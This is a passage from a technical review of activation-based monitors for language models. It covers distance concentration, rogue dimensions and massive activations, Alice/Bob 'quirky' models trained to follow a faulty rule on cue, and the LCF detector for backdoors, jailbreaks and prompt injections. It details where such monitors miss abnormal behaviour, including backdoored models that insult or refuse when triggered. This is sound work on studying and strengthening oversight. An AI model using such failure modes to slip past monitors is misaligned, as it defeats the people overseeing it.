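In high dimensions, a few items, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while most items are near neighbours of hardly any. This is called hubness. For a given query, the squared distance to a reference example depends partly on how far that example is from the centre of the data. In the case with normal coordinates, the example's distance from the centre accounts for a third of the variation in squared distance. Because this distance is the same for every query, examples near the centre are more likely to be among any query's nearest neighbours.

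Hubness undermines detectors that score an item by how rarely it appears in other items' neighbour lists. *CFOF* (Angiulli, 2019) tested such a score on uniform random data. On a scale where 1 is the most anomalous, about 20% of the items scored at least 0.8 with 10 dimensions, and the vast majority scored close to 1 with 10,000. Detectors that measure the distance to the k-th neighbour don't fail this way, but hubs probably make their alarms harder to interpret, because an analyst who looks up the reference examples nearest to flagged conversations may keep finding the same few central ones.

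Angiulli's own score, CFOF, measures how long every item's neighbour list must be before a given item appears in a set share of the lists, such as 1%. He proves that this score does not concentrate, however many dimensions there are. He also used six real data sets, with 128 to 20,531 features, to test how standardisation affects the score. His measure, the concentration ratio, is the standard deviation of the highest 10% of scores divided by the median score. Despite its name, a higher ratio means the outliers stand out more.

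Standardising the features raised the ratio for CFOF on all six data sets. On pictures of handwritten digits, it rose from 1.7 to 23.0. For a detector based on nearest-neighbour distances, the ratio rose from 0.06 to 1.18 on the digits but fell from 0.41 to 0.32 on recordings of people doing sports.

A higher ratio is not necessarily an improvement. In the digit pictures, one pixel contains ink in only one of 10,000 images. After standardisation, that image has a value of about 100 in this pixel, which adds about 10,000 to its squared distance from the centre. The other 697 pixels together add about 697 on average. The image stands out because of a speck of ink, whatever digit it shows. Angiulli attributes the higher scores to such nearly empty features and writes that he is not arguing that normalising always makes sense.

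### Three kinds of imbalance

The calculations with 4,096 coordinates assumed that all coordinates have the same distribution. In language models they don't, and researchers describe the imbalance in three ways:

- **Anisotropy:** the activations point in similar directions, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity.
- **Rogue dimensions:** a few coordinates have values far from zero, or a much larger variance than the rest, across most tokens.
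- **Massive activations:** a few coordinates take extreme values at a few tokens, often the first token of the text.

A rogue dimension can cause anisotropy by itself. Suppose two vectors of 1,000 coordinates share the value 100 in one coordinate, and their other coordinates are drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The shared coordinate adds 10,000 to their dot product, and each vector has a squared length of about 10,999, so their cosine similarity is about 0.91. Without that coordinate, it is about 0. The Euclidean distance is about 44.7 in both cases, because the shared value cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other.

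If the large coordinate has the same value in every item, it pushes all cosine similarities towards 1, but the other coordinates still determine how the similarities differ. If the large coordinate varies between items with a standard deviation of 100, it accounts for 91% of the average squared distance and largely determines the ranking.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four language models from 2018 and 2019 whose activations have 768 coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average similarity. The largest coordinate in XLNet's final layer had a mean of 180, while the others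 had a mean of about −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.77. In Word2Vec and GloVe, older systems that give each word one fixed vector, no coordinate contributed more than about 11%.

To test whether these coordinates also determined which tokens looked similar, the researchers deleted them and compared the new similarities with the old ones. In XLNet's final layer, the new similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones after one coordinate was deleted. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82% after one deletion and 23% after three.

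The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. A monitor that compared raw activations from these models would therefore have measured position and punctuation more than meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel also set single coordinates to zero and found, from the changes in the model's predictions, that the coordinates that dominated similarity did not dominate the predictions. As a remedy, they standardised every coordinate, which made cosine similarity agree better with people's judgements of how similar words are.

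### Newer models

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the imbalance in 19 encoders, models that turn a text into a single vector. Some were ordinary language models, and others were embedders, models trained to give similar texts similar vectors. For six of the encoders, the table shows the largest coordinate's share of the total variance and the share it would have if all coordinates had equal variance.

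| Encoder | Type | Share of the largest coordinate | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | language model | 41.1% | 0.13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | language model | 15.0% | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | language model | 3.2% | 0.02% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | embedder | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| BERT-base | language model | 1.5% | 0.13% |
| BGE-large | embedder | 0.2% | 0.10% |

The scales are therefore very unequal in most ordinary language models and nearly equal in most embedders. Training for similarity doesn't always remove the imbalance, which remains in E5-Mistral. The first half of premise 2 largely doesn't apply to a monitor that compares texts using a well-balanced embedder, but it does apply to one that reads raw activations from Qwen2.5-7B.

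The imbalance also weakens distance concentration. The participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², estimates how many directions the data use, where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. It equals D when all D variances are equal. For bell-shaped data with a participation ratio of R, distances typically vary by about 1/√(2R) of their mean. That is 1.1% in the example with 4,096 equal coordinates. Parupudi's figure for Mistral-7B is 0.4% of its dimensions, or about 16, which would give a variation of about 18%. Near and far neighbours are then easy to tell apart, but mainly by their positions along a few directions.

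Parupudi compared 19 similarity measures on seven collections of sentence pairs with human labels, scoring each measure by its rank correlation with the labels. In nine encoders, the largest coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. On these encoders, cosine similarity had an average correlation of 0.324, and a measure that compares only the rank order of the coordinates within each vector scored 0.053 higher. Sums of absolute differences and distances with p = 0.5 also scored higher than cosine similarity. On the ten more balanced encoders, no measure did noticeably better than cosine similarity.

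These alternatives limit the influence of large coordinates. If two vectors differ by 100 in the first coordinate and by 1 in each of 999 others, the first coordinate contributes 91% of the sum of squared differences. Its share is 9% when p = 1 and 1% when p = 0.5.

To test whether the dominant directions caused the poor results, Parupudi removed the ten principal components with the largest variances. On the nine unbalanced encoders, the score for cosine similarity rose to 0.417, and the best alternative's advantage over it shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. On the balanced encoders, removing the top components lowered the score for cosine similarity by 0.014, because those directions carried useful information.

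This is a version of the test that premise 4 requires, applied to sentence similarity instead of harm. Removing the dominant directions improved the results, but it closed only about a third of the gap to the balanced encoders, on which cosine similarity averaged 0.602. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different models, but it suggests that unequal scale was not the main reason for the weaker results.

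### Massive activations

Extreme values at single tokens remain common in recent models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 open models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts (about 19.5 million tokens). They counted a value as a massive activation if it was greater than 100 and more than 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same token's vector. Twenty of the 24 models had at least one.

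The largest activation value was 122 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model and 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B, where the median absolute value in the same vector was 31. It also differed greatly between models of similar size, reaching 35,328 in Qwen3-32B but only 1,512 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only part of its network for each token. In Ling-mini, it grew during training from 7,648 to 10,240 over four successive versions. A reference set collected from one version of a model may therefore have the wrong scale for the next.

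A model can fail the test for massive activations and still have very unequal coordinates. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed because its largest value, 7,968, was only 574 times the median in its vector, but that ratio is more than enough for one coordinate to dominate a Euclidean distance.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how the extreme values arise in Llama and Qwen models. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and that total is the activation a monitor usually reads. The process has three stages:

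1. One or two blocks near the start of the model add huge values in a few coordinates of a few tokens. The block responds roughly to the square of how well a token's vector matches one particular direction, so a close match produces an extreme output.
2. The following blocks add values that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the spike stays almost unchanged through the middle of the model.
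3. One or a few late blocks add nearly the same values with the opposite sign, which cancels the spike.

In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the spike in activation values appears in layer 2 and disappears in layer 31. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B the spike arises in a single layer, at the first token. From that layer on, the first token's vector was nearly the same for texts from different tasks. The vector gives a monitor almost no information about the input, although its values are the largest in the model.

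The spikes are still useful to the model. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied hybrid models, which include Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. In a full attention layer, each token can draw on every earlier token directly. Hybrid models replace most of these layers with ones that need less computation and keep a running summary of fixed size. The spikes peaked just before the full attention layers. Deleting the four largest coordinates at each of these points reduced average accuracy on benchmarks by 21.9% to 63.6%.

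A model can depend on a value that carries no information about the input, just as a formula can depend on a constant. A monitor can safely delete the spikes from its own copy of the activations because this doesn't change the model's computation.

### What this means for a monitor

None of these studies tested a monitor, so their consequences for monitoring are inferences. Those consequences depend on which layer the monitor reads, how it combines activations across tokens, and whether it reads the activations before or after the model normalises them.

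Kramár and colleagues read a layer near the middle of Gemini. In the Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues studied, the spikes occur in the middle layers. Reading the last layer would avoid most spikes but not necessarily the rogue dimensions, which Timkey and van Schijndel found to be strongest in late layers. In a hybrid model, moving the monitor by one layer could change the scale of some coordinates severalfold. In a hybrid that Su and colleagues tested with one full attention layer in every 12, the layers between two spikes kept only about 18% of the peak value on average, compared with 78% when one layer in every three used full attention.

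Many monitors average the activations of all tokens to get one vector per conversation. Suppose the first token has the value 10,000 in one coordinate, the other tokens have values near 0 in that coordinate, and all other values vary independently with variance 1. After averaging, the large coordinate is about 100 in a conversation of 100 tokens and about 10 in one of 1,000 tokens, so it has become a measure of length. With 4,096 coordinates, it accounts for more than 99% of the squared distance between these two conversations. If the reference set consisted of long conversations, the monitor would flag short ones.

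Leaving out the first token solves this problem if only that token has a spike. The monitor loses nothing, because in these models a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the first token's activation can't reflect anything later in the conversation.

Reading only the last token usually avoids the spikes too, but it doesn't give the coordinates equal variance. Parupudi used the last token for Qwen2.5-7B, and the model's largest coordinate still held 15% of the variance. A later section covers how much the choice of tokens changes a monitor's results.

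Some detectors store the activation of every token instead of one vector per conversation, so the reference set contains the spikes as outliers. If one token in 500 has the value 10,000 in a coordinate where the others have a standard deviation of 1, the coordinate's standard deviation over the whole set is about 447. Standardisation divides by this number, so the coordinate then has almost no effect on distances between ordinary tokens. Robust scaling would avoid this. The damage may be small in either case, because it affects only a few coordinates out of thousands.

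**The normalisation.** Before each block of a typical language model reads an activation h with d coordinates, a normalisation step called RMSNorm rescales it:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

After normalisation, every vector has length √d, so with 4,096 coordinates no single value can exceed 64. A token with the value 10,000 in one coordinate and values around 1 elsewhere is about 10,000 away from an ordinary token before normalisation. Afterwards, its large coordinate is 64, its other values are around 0.006, and it is about 90.5 away from an ordinary token, which is also the distance between two unrelated ordinary tokens.

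Massive activations therefore affect a monitor much less if it reads activations after this normalisation step. In the example with 100 and 1,000 tokens, the large coordinate would account for less than 1% of the squared distance between the two averages. But if the monitor averages before normalising, the large coordinate still dominates the resulting vector.

Like the unit-length scaling in Mahalanobis++, RMSNorm leaves the imbalance between coordinates unchanged, so rogue dimensions remain. Models also scale each normalised coordinate by a learned weight, but these weights are trained to help the model predict text and may not suit detecting harm. Two monitors that both use "normalised" activations can produce different rankings if one takes the activations before this multiplication and the other takes them after it. Standardisation would cancel the weights, as it cancels any change of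 unit.

### Sparse autoencoders

A monitor can also translate an activation into other features before it measures distances. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or a request for a password. In a common design, the network first computes the features f from the activation x, then a reconstruction x̂ from the features:

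f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ are learned. Each column of W₂ is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, so most features are zero for any given token. λ sets the balance between them.

Distances between these feature vectors depend largely on which features two items share. Suppose the dictionary has 32,768 features and each item has 50 active ones, all with the value 1. Two items with no active features in common are at a distance of √100, or 10. If they share 40 of the 50, the distance is √20, or about 4.5. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) shows that, for sparse vectors in general, the contrast between near and far items grows as the vectors become sparser,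 under a condition on how the non-zero values are distributed. This is a reason to expect clearer differences between items in such a space, although the features of an autoencoder may not meet the condition.

Distances in the space of features exaggerate the difference between near-synonyms. If two features stand for almost the same thing, with directions of length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, activating one instead of the other at strength 1 moves the original activation by only about 0.45. In the space of features, the same change is a distance of √2, or about 1.41, as it would be for two unrelated features.

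Rarely active features also make scaling difficult. If a feature is active in only one of 10,000 reference examples, that example gets a standardised value of about 100, like the nearly blank pixel in Angiulli's digits. Robust scaling fails for these features, as for any feature that is usually zero. Without scaling, the features with the largest typical values dominate the distance.

An autoencoder can also inherit the imbalance of the activations it was trained on. The reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² is a squared Euclidean distance, so errors in large coordinates contribute the most to it. If one coordinate holds 15% of the variance, training strongly favours reproducing it well, possibly at the expense of weaker signals. Standardising the activations before training would reduce this effect, and leaving out the first token would keep part of the dictionary from being used to represent that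 token's very large activations.

A dictionary is also limited to what occurred in its training data. If new behaviour moves the activation in a direction that no feature covers, the feature vector may look ordinary while the reconstruction error grows. A monitor that measures distances only between feature vectors would miss the change, so the score should include the error. The builder must then decide how much to weight the error relative to the features, which is again a choice of scale.

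## Detectors tested on models trained to answer wrongly on cue

Premise 4 is that monitors make errors because of feature scale and outliers, not because the signal is missing. To test this, researchers need a model whose abnormal behaviour they control, so they know which alarms are correct. They can get one by training a model to follow a bad rule whenever a certain cue appears.

### Ordinary answers for unusual reasons

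Mechanistic anomaly detection is ARC's name for flagging outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. ARC's 2022 note gives the example of a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In every trusted case, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. On a new input, the model may predict the same picture because a thief will leave a fake, and the detector should flag that prediction.

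In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner describes a task in which the builder has a model, some trusted inputs on which its behaviour counts as normal, and some untrusted inputs, a few or many of which are anomalous. No definition of an anomalous mechanism is generally accepted, so experiments use substitutes such as distances between activations. Jenner warns that tests with known answers may all be bad proxies for realistic cases.

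### An early filter for harmful requests

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used such a distance to detect harmful requests to an early Anthropic assistant. They estimated a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ from the activations of ordinary requests for help. Their score adapts the relative Mahalanobis distance to a reference set without classes:

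score(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (x − μ)

The second term is the diagonal version of the squared distance, which ignores correlations. The difference is large for unusual combinations of features. In the earlier example of tool calls and results, the busy conversation A scores about −4, and conversation B, whose results are missing, scores 792. But like the relative distance, the score can cancel real anomalies, in this case those in a feature uncorrelated with the others.

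The score reached its best AUROC, about 0.85, in the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters. It did better than the plain Mahalanobis distance in every layer and at every model size. Bai and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the same kind of activations with ten harmful examples, copied until they balanced the harmless ones, and the AUROC rose to 0.94. A model 4,000 times smaller reached 0.86 with ten examples.

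The activations therefore contained a signal that the distance did not fully use. This may be because the classifier could learn which directions matter. The features' units are an unlikely explanation, because neither term of the score depends on them when the inverse is exact.

### Training a model to follow a faulty rule

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 12 data sets of questions with two possible answers. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and by a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. Three of the faulty rules are:

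- **Addition:** accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The model then accepts 25 + 32 = 67 and rejects the correct result, 57.
- **Population:** say that a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants if it is in one of the ten most populous countries.
- **Sentiment:** call a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

A faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. Those cases still count as anomalous, because the task is to detect whether the model used the rule, not whether its answer is wrong.

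Mallen and colleagues gave the detector a reference set containing only Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each data set. The detector then had to tell Bob's hardest quarter from Alice's hardest quarter. They chose this design because people may be able to check a capable model's answers only on easy questions. They trained a probe on each layer to judge whether a statement was true, and used the outputs of all the probes as features. With these few dozen features, the Mahalanobis distance reached an average AUROC of up to 0.95.

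Every normal prompt in this test contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could separate them by the name alone. The Mahalanobis distance gives large weights to directions with little variance in the reference set, where the name was always "Alice". Any other name could therefore have raised the score, whatever rule the model used.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 "Alice-like" names and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The reference set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test set used the last twelve names of each kind. Normal test prompts therefore also had unfamiliar names, so a detector could not succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name. On Mistral 7B, Mahalanobis distance detection got worse, or at least no better, on every task except modular addition (arithmetic that wraps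 around, as on a clock). EleutherAI, the research group behind both studies, reports in its first update on this work that the older probe-based detector also got worse, although a good probe ought to ignore names.

### Strong on arithmetic, weak elsewhere

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each data set. They used several kinds of features:

- the activations themselves
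- the features of a sparse autoencoder
- activations after a normalising flow, a learned transformation that gives data a simpler distribution
- attribution effects, which estimate how the model's answer would change if one replaced the output of an attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) with its average.

Without access to test data, the Mahalanobis distance on activations reached a mean AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, while LOF reached 0.846 and 0.762. EleutherAI's first update had reported 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, so it is uncertain which of the two detectors is better on that model. A probe trained to recognise common misconceptions reached only 0.642, and a method that rephrased the question performed at chance.

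The averages hide a large difference between tasks. The table gives AUROCs for detectors that combine all the layers they read.

| Task | Mistral, LOF | Llama, LOF | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama learned the faulty rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | yes |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | yes |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 | 1.000 | yes |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.964 | yes |
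| Squaring | – | 0.915 | 1.000 | yes |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.581 | 0.491 | yes |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.488 | 0.541 | yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 0.583 | 0.517 | no |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.619 | 0.572 | 0.365 | no |
| Whether one sentence implies another (NLI) | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.532 | no |

On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance averages 0.99 on the arithmetic tasks and 0.49 on the others. In three of the failures, Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so the detector was not really at fault. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but their averages for Llama equal the means of all ten rows. Without those three tasks, the averages are 0.86 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.84 for LOF.

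The results on population and sentiment are more worrying, because Llama did follow the faulty rules there and both detectors still stayed close to chance. EleutherAI called the results discouraging in its second update, since a model could develop practically important abnormal behaviour that these methods miss. The group lowered the priority of work on the problem. Llama was the more capable of the two models, which contrasts with Bai and colleagues' finding that detection was easier in larger models, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

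Good detection results can also be misleading. Mistral hardly learned the faulty rule for modular addition, but LOF still separated the two groups of prompts almost perfectly. LOF probably detected the difference between the groups of names, which fine-tuning had taught the model to represent, rather than a difference in how the model calculated.

### How far apart the two behaviours are

Johnston and colleagues found that detection depended closely on how far apart the Alice and Bob activations were. Their measure of class separation is

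S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_D²)

S is the squared distance between the means of the two groups, divided by the total variance of all the test activations, pooled across both groups. No detector did well when S was below about 0.01, and few did badly when it was above about 0.1. EleutherAI's second update describes an S-shaped curve between the two regions. The exceptions were population, addition and subtraction, where detection worked fairly well in certain layers of Mistral despite low separation.

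An idealised case shows why there might be such limits. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with variance 1 within both groups, and the groups are of equal size. At S = 0.01, the two means are 6.4 standard deviations apart, so a linear classifier trained with labels could separate the groups almost perfectly. But a detector that measures distance from Alice's mean adds up the variation in all 4,096 coordinates. The squared distance for normal items averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. Bob's items average only 41 more, which gives an AUROC of about 0.63. At S = 0.1, Bob's items average about 420 more, and the AUROC is 0.999.

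Real activations have very unequal variances, so the close match with the observed limits may be partly luck. Still, the calculation shows that separation can be low even when the signal is strong in one direction, if the signal is small compared with the variation in all the others.

Class separation (S) also depends on feature scale. If one uninformative coordinate accounts for 90% of the total variance, S is a tenth of what it would be without that coordinate, although the groups are just as easy to tell apart. Feature scale may therefore cause both a low S and a detector's failure, so researchers can't use a low S to rule out a problem with scale. Builders also can't use S to predict whether a monitor will work, because calculating it requires labelled examples of the abnormal behaviour.

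A large change in a model's answers can come with a small change in its activations. In EleutherAI's second update, separation in the activations explained only 9% of the variance in the same measure calculated from the model's outputs.

### Do the detectors agree because scale is unimportant?

Across data sets and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of LOF and at 0.99 with those of a much simpler score. That score is the number of sparse autoencoder features that are active on a new item but were never active in the reference set.

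These three scores treat scale differently. LOF uses distances between raw activations, the Mahalanobis distance reweights every direction, and the count ignores how strongly a feature is active. If scale caused most of the errors, switching between them should have changed which tasks failed. The Mahalanobis distance also gave nearly the same result on each data set after the normalising flow reshaped the activations. This suggests that scaling matters little here, because the signal is either large enough for any detector or too small for all of them.

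The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. For the two Llama columns in the table, the correlation is 0.96 across all ten tasks but about −0.4 within both the five arithmetic tasks and the other five. Five tasks are too few for the negative sign to mean much, but the high overall figure comes entirely from the gap between the two groups. Johnston and colleagues' correlations also compare AUROCs, and two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.75 on a task while missing different items.

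The other reading is that these detectors all miss the same kind of signal, as in the simulation by Ren and colleagues, where a strong signal in one direction was lost among many other directions. Attribution effects support this reading, because they measure something else and their results had a correlation of only 0.60 with the Mahalanobis results. On NLI with Mistral, LOF scored 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on attribution effects, so the model contained a signal that LOF did not detect in the activations. Such cases were the exception, and attribution effects did worse overall.

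On population and sentiment, Llama answers the same question differently depending on the name, so some activation must differ by the time it answers. The signal therefore can't be missing from the whole model, although it may be absent from particular layers. The shared blind spot explains these two failures better than a missing signal does.

The choice of distance sometimes matters. Bai and colleagues' score beat the plain Mahalanobis distance on harmful requests, but Mallen and colleagues and Johnston and colleagues found that it did worse than the plain distance on the Alice and Bob tasks. Changing the features' units affects neither score when the covariance matrix is inverted exactly, so the difference in results probably comes from how the scores weight combinations of features.

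### Using unlabelled test data

A detector can find the right direction without labels if it has access to many untrusted items at once. The quantum entropy score, which Johnston and colleagues adapted from SPECTRE, works in three steps:

1. Whiten the test data with the covariance matrix of the reference set.
2. Find the direction in which the whitened test data vary most.
3. Score each item by a mixture of its Mahalanobis distance from the reference mean and its distance along that direction alone.

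Suppose there are 1,000 whitened directions, and half of the test items have shifted by 6 standard deviations in one of them. The Mahalanobis distance gives an AUROC of only 0.71. But the test data have a variance of 10 in the shifted direction, so step 2 easily identifies that direction. Distance along it then separates the two groups almost perfectly.

On Mistral, the quantum entropy score reached a mean AUROC of 0.936. With the same kind of activations, it outperformed the Mahalanobis distance on sentiment (0.975 versus 0.687) and NLI (0.814 versus 0.568), which is further evidence of a blind spot in the Mahalanobis distance. On Llama, the mean was 0.791. AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.789 for sentiment, but only from 0.491 to 0.538 for population.

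The method suits a monitor only if anomalies of one kind are common. If only one item in 10,000 had moved by 6 in the example, the variance in that direction would be 1.004 instead of 10, and step 2 would not find it. The score also needs a batch of untrusted items, so it can't catch the first dangerous action as it happens.

### When the normal answers change too

In two data sets, easy and hard questions had opposite answers. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The population questions asked whether a city had more than 30,000 people. The easy ones were about large cities and the hard ones about small cities, so the correct answer was always yes for the easy questions and always no for the hard ones. Johnston and colleagues had not intended this shift but kept both data sets to see how the detectors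 would perform.

A correct "false" to a hard science question is benign novelty, because the reference set contains almost no such answers. Bob's rule accepts an answer if it appears in the accompanying text. When Bob's answer to a hard question differs from the correct one, the correct answer is nearly always "false" and Bob's is "true", so Bob's item looks more like the reference set. On these questions, one of the LOF detectors in EleutherAI's first update had an AUROC of 0.079 with Mistral, meaning that it ranked the normal item as more anomalous in 92% of pairs. This suggests that the detector was responding to the answer rather than the rule.

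Scale could contribute to this error. Any direction that encodes the answer has very little variance in the reference set, so standardisation or whitening would give it a large weight. But the shift does not always prevent detection. LOF reached an AUROC of 0.987 for Mistral on population, even though the answers were completely reversed.

### The missing experiment on scaling

The first update contains two comparisons that come close to testing premise 4. In one, EleutherAI restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the top principal components of Mistral's activations. The AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.754 on hemisphere but rose from 0.687 to 0.760 on sentiment, so the weighting of directions mattered considerably. But the restriction also removed information, so its effect can't be attributed to scale alone.

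In the other comparison, the group combined activations and attribution effects in two ways. One merged them into a single vector before calculating the Mahalanobis distance, and the other averaged their separate distances.

| Task, Mistral | Activations | Attribution effects | Merged features | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.404 | 0.586 | 0.435 |
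| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.876 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.927 | 1.000 | 0.939 |

The merged detector mostly behaves like the activation detector, probably because thousands of activation coordinates outweigh a few dozen attribution effects. The averaged scores behave like the attribution detector's, probably because its distances had a larger spread and so dominated the average. This would be the feature-scale problem again, affecting scores instead of features. Dividing each detector's distances by their standard deviation on normal items before averaging would test this explanation.

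A direct test would be the rescaling described under premise 4. The best detector for it would be LOF or the distance to the k-th neighbour, because changes of unit don't affect an exact Mahalanobis distance. Researchers would compare raw, standardised and robustly scaled activations, and would also try removing the few coordinates with the largest variances. A linear classifier trained on labelled Alice and Bob examples, and tested on names it had not seen, would show how much signal the same activations contain. Llama's results on population and sentiment are the most useful place to start, because the model does behave abnormally there and the detectors fail.

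The existing experiments can't test premise 4's claim about contamination either, because every reference example came from an Alice-like prompt. Adding unlabeled Bob-like prompts to the reference set at rates of 1%, 5% and 10% would show how much contamination it takes to cause masking.

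## Monitors that rescale or cluster before scoring

The detectors in the Alice and Bob experiments mostly used features at the scale the model produced. Some other monitors use a deliberately chosen scale, so they are a better test of premise 3, that the remedies in use do not remove the dependence on feature scale and outliers.

### Standardising what each layer adds

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, describe a monitor for three threats: backdoors, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or other material that the model processes). Their monitor, LCF, reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. If h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ, LCF works in five steps:

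1. Subtract successive activations: δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ. The result is what one layer adds to the running total.
2. Standardise each coordinate of δ_ℓ, using means and standard deviations from 200 normal prompts, and take the length of the resulting vector. This is the layer's score, s_ℓ.
3. Standardise each layer's score across the 200 prompts, which gives z_ℓ.
4. Combine the values z_ℓ into a single Mahalanobis distance D, using a covariance matrix with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage.
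5. Flag the prompt if D exceeds a threshold that 10% of normal prompts should exceed.

The subtraction in step 1 removes any value that stays the same from one layer to the next. Massive activations barely change through the middle of a model, so they mostly cancel.

Step 2 cancels the units of the coordinates, and step 3 cancels the units of the layer scores. Shrinkage makes a distance depend on units when features have unequal variances, but LCF applies it after standardisation, when every z_ℓ has variance 1. A builder could multiply any coordinate of δ_ℓ by 1,000, recalibrate, and get the same D for every prompt. What premise 3 says about units is therefore false for LCF.

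Steps 3 and 4 also catch prompts that are unusually close to the mean. If s_ℓ is normally 64 with a standard deviation of 2, a score of 50 gives z_ℓ = −7, which is as unusual as +7. The plain Mahalanobis distance does not catch them, which is why it accepted vectors of zeros in Müller and Hein's test.

LCF has less protection against outliers, because it uses ordinary means and standard deviations. A single prompt among the 200 that lies 20 standard deviations out in some coordinate raises the estimated spread by a factor of 1.7 and cuts the coordinate's weight to a third. The threshold is less sensitive to outliers. If 5% of the reference prompts were attacks with very high scores, the threshold would move only to the level that about 5% of the clean prompts exceed. In exchange, the false positive rate is high.

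### Results, including the two excluded models

Min and colleagues trained 56 models with backdoors, one for each combination of four base models, seven kinds of trigger and two bad behaviours (insulting the user and refusing to answer). The table gives LCF's average false positive rate and the average share of triggered prompts that got past it.

| Base model | Missed, all 14 backdoors | Missed, without the excluded backdoor | False positive rate, all 14 |
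|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | – | 15.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | – | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.6% |

The researchers excluded one backdoor on Llama and one on Qwen2.5-14B, where LCF missed about 77% of triggered prompts. They explain that these models also gave backdoor-like answers to normal prompts, so the scores of normal and triggered prompts overlapped. In effect, the reference set was contaminated because the model processed its harmless prompts abnormally.

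Someone who downloads a model doesn't know whether it has this fault, so the averages over all 14 backdoors are the fairer guide. The two failures may be cases of masking. Researchers could test this by removing the reference prompts that got bad answers and refitting the detector. The best single layer reached an AUROC of only 0.67 on both models, but this doesn't rule out masking, because the layer's score also used the contaminated means and spreads.

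The false positive rates are well above the intended 10%. Min and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. Random error should make the rate too low about as often as too high, yet it fell below 10% in only two of the 56 tests. The tests may share calibration prompts, which would make their errors similar, but a bias seems more likely.

One possible source is the calibration. To find a realistic threshold, LCF rescores each reference prompt after leaving it out of the covariance matrix, but keeps it in the means and standard deviations from step 2. With 200 prompts, this makes the squared layer scores of new normal prompts about 2% higher on average than those of the reference prompts. If a layer had 4,096 independent coordinates, 2% would be 0.9 standard deviations. Real coordinates are correlated, so the effect is probably smaller.

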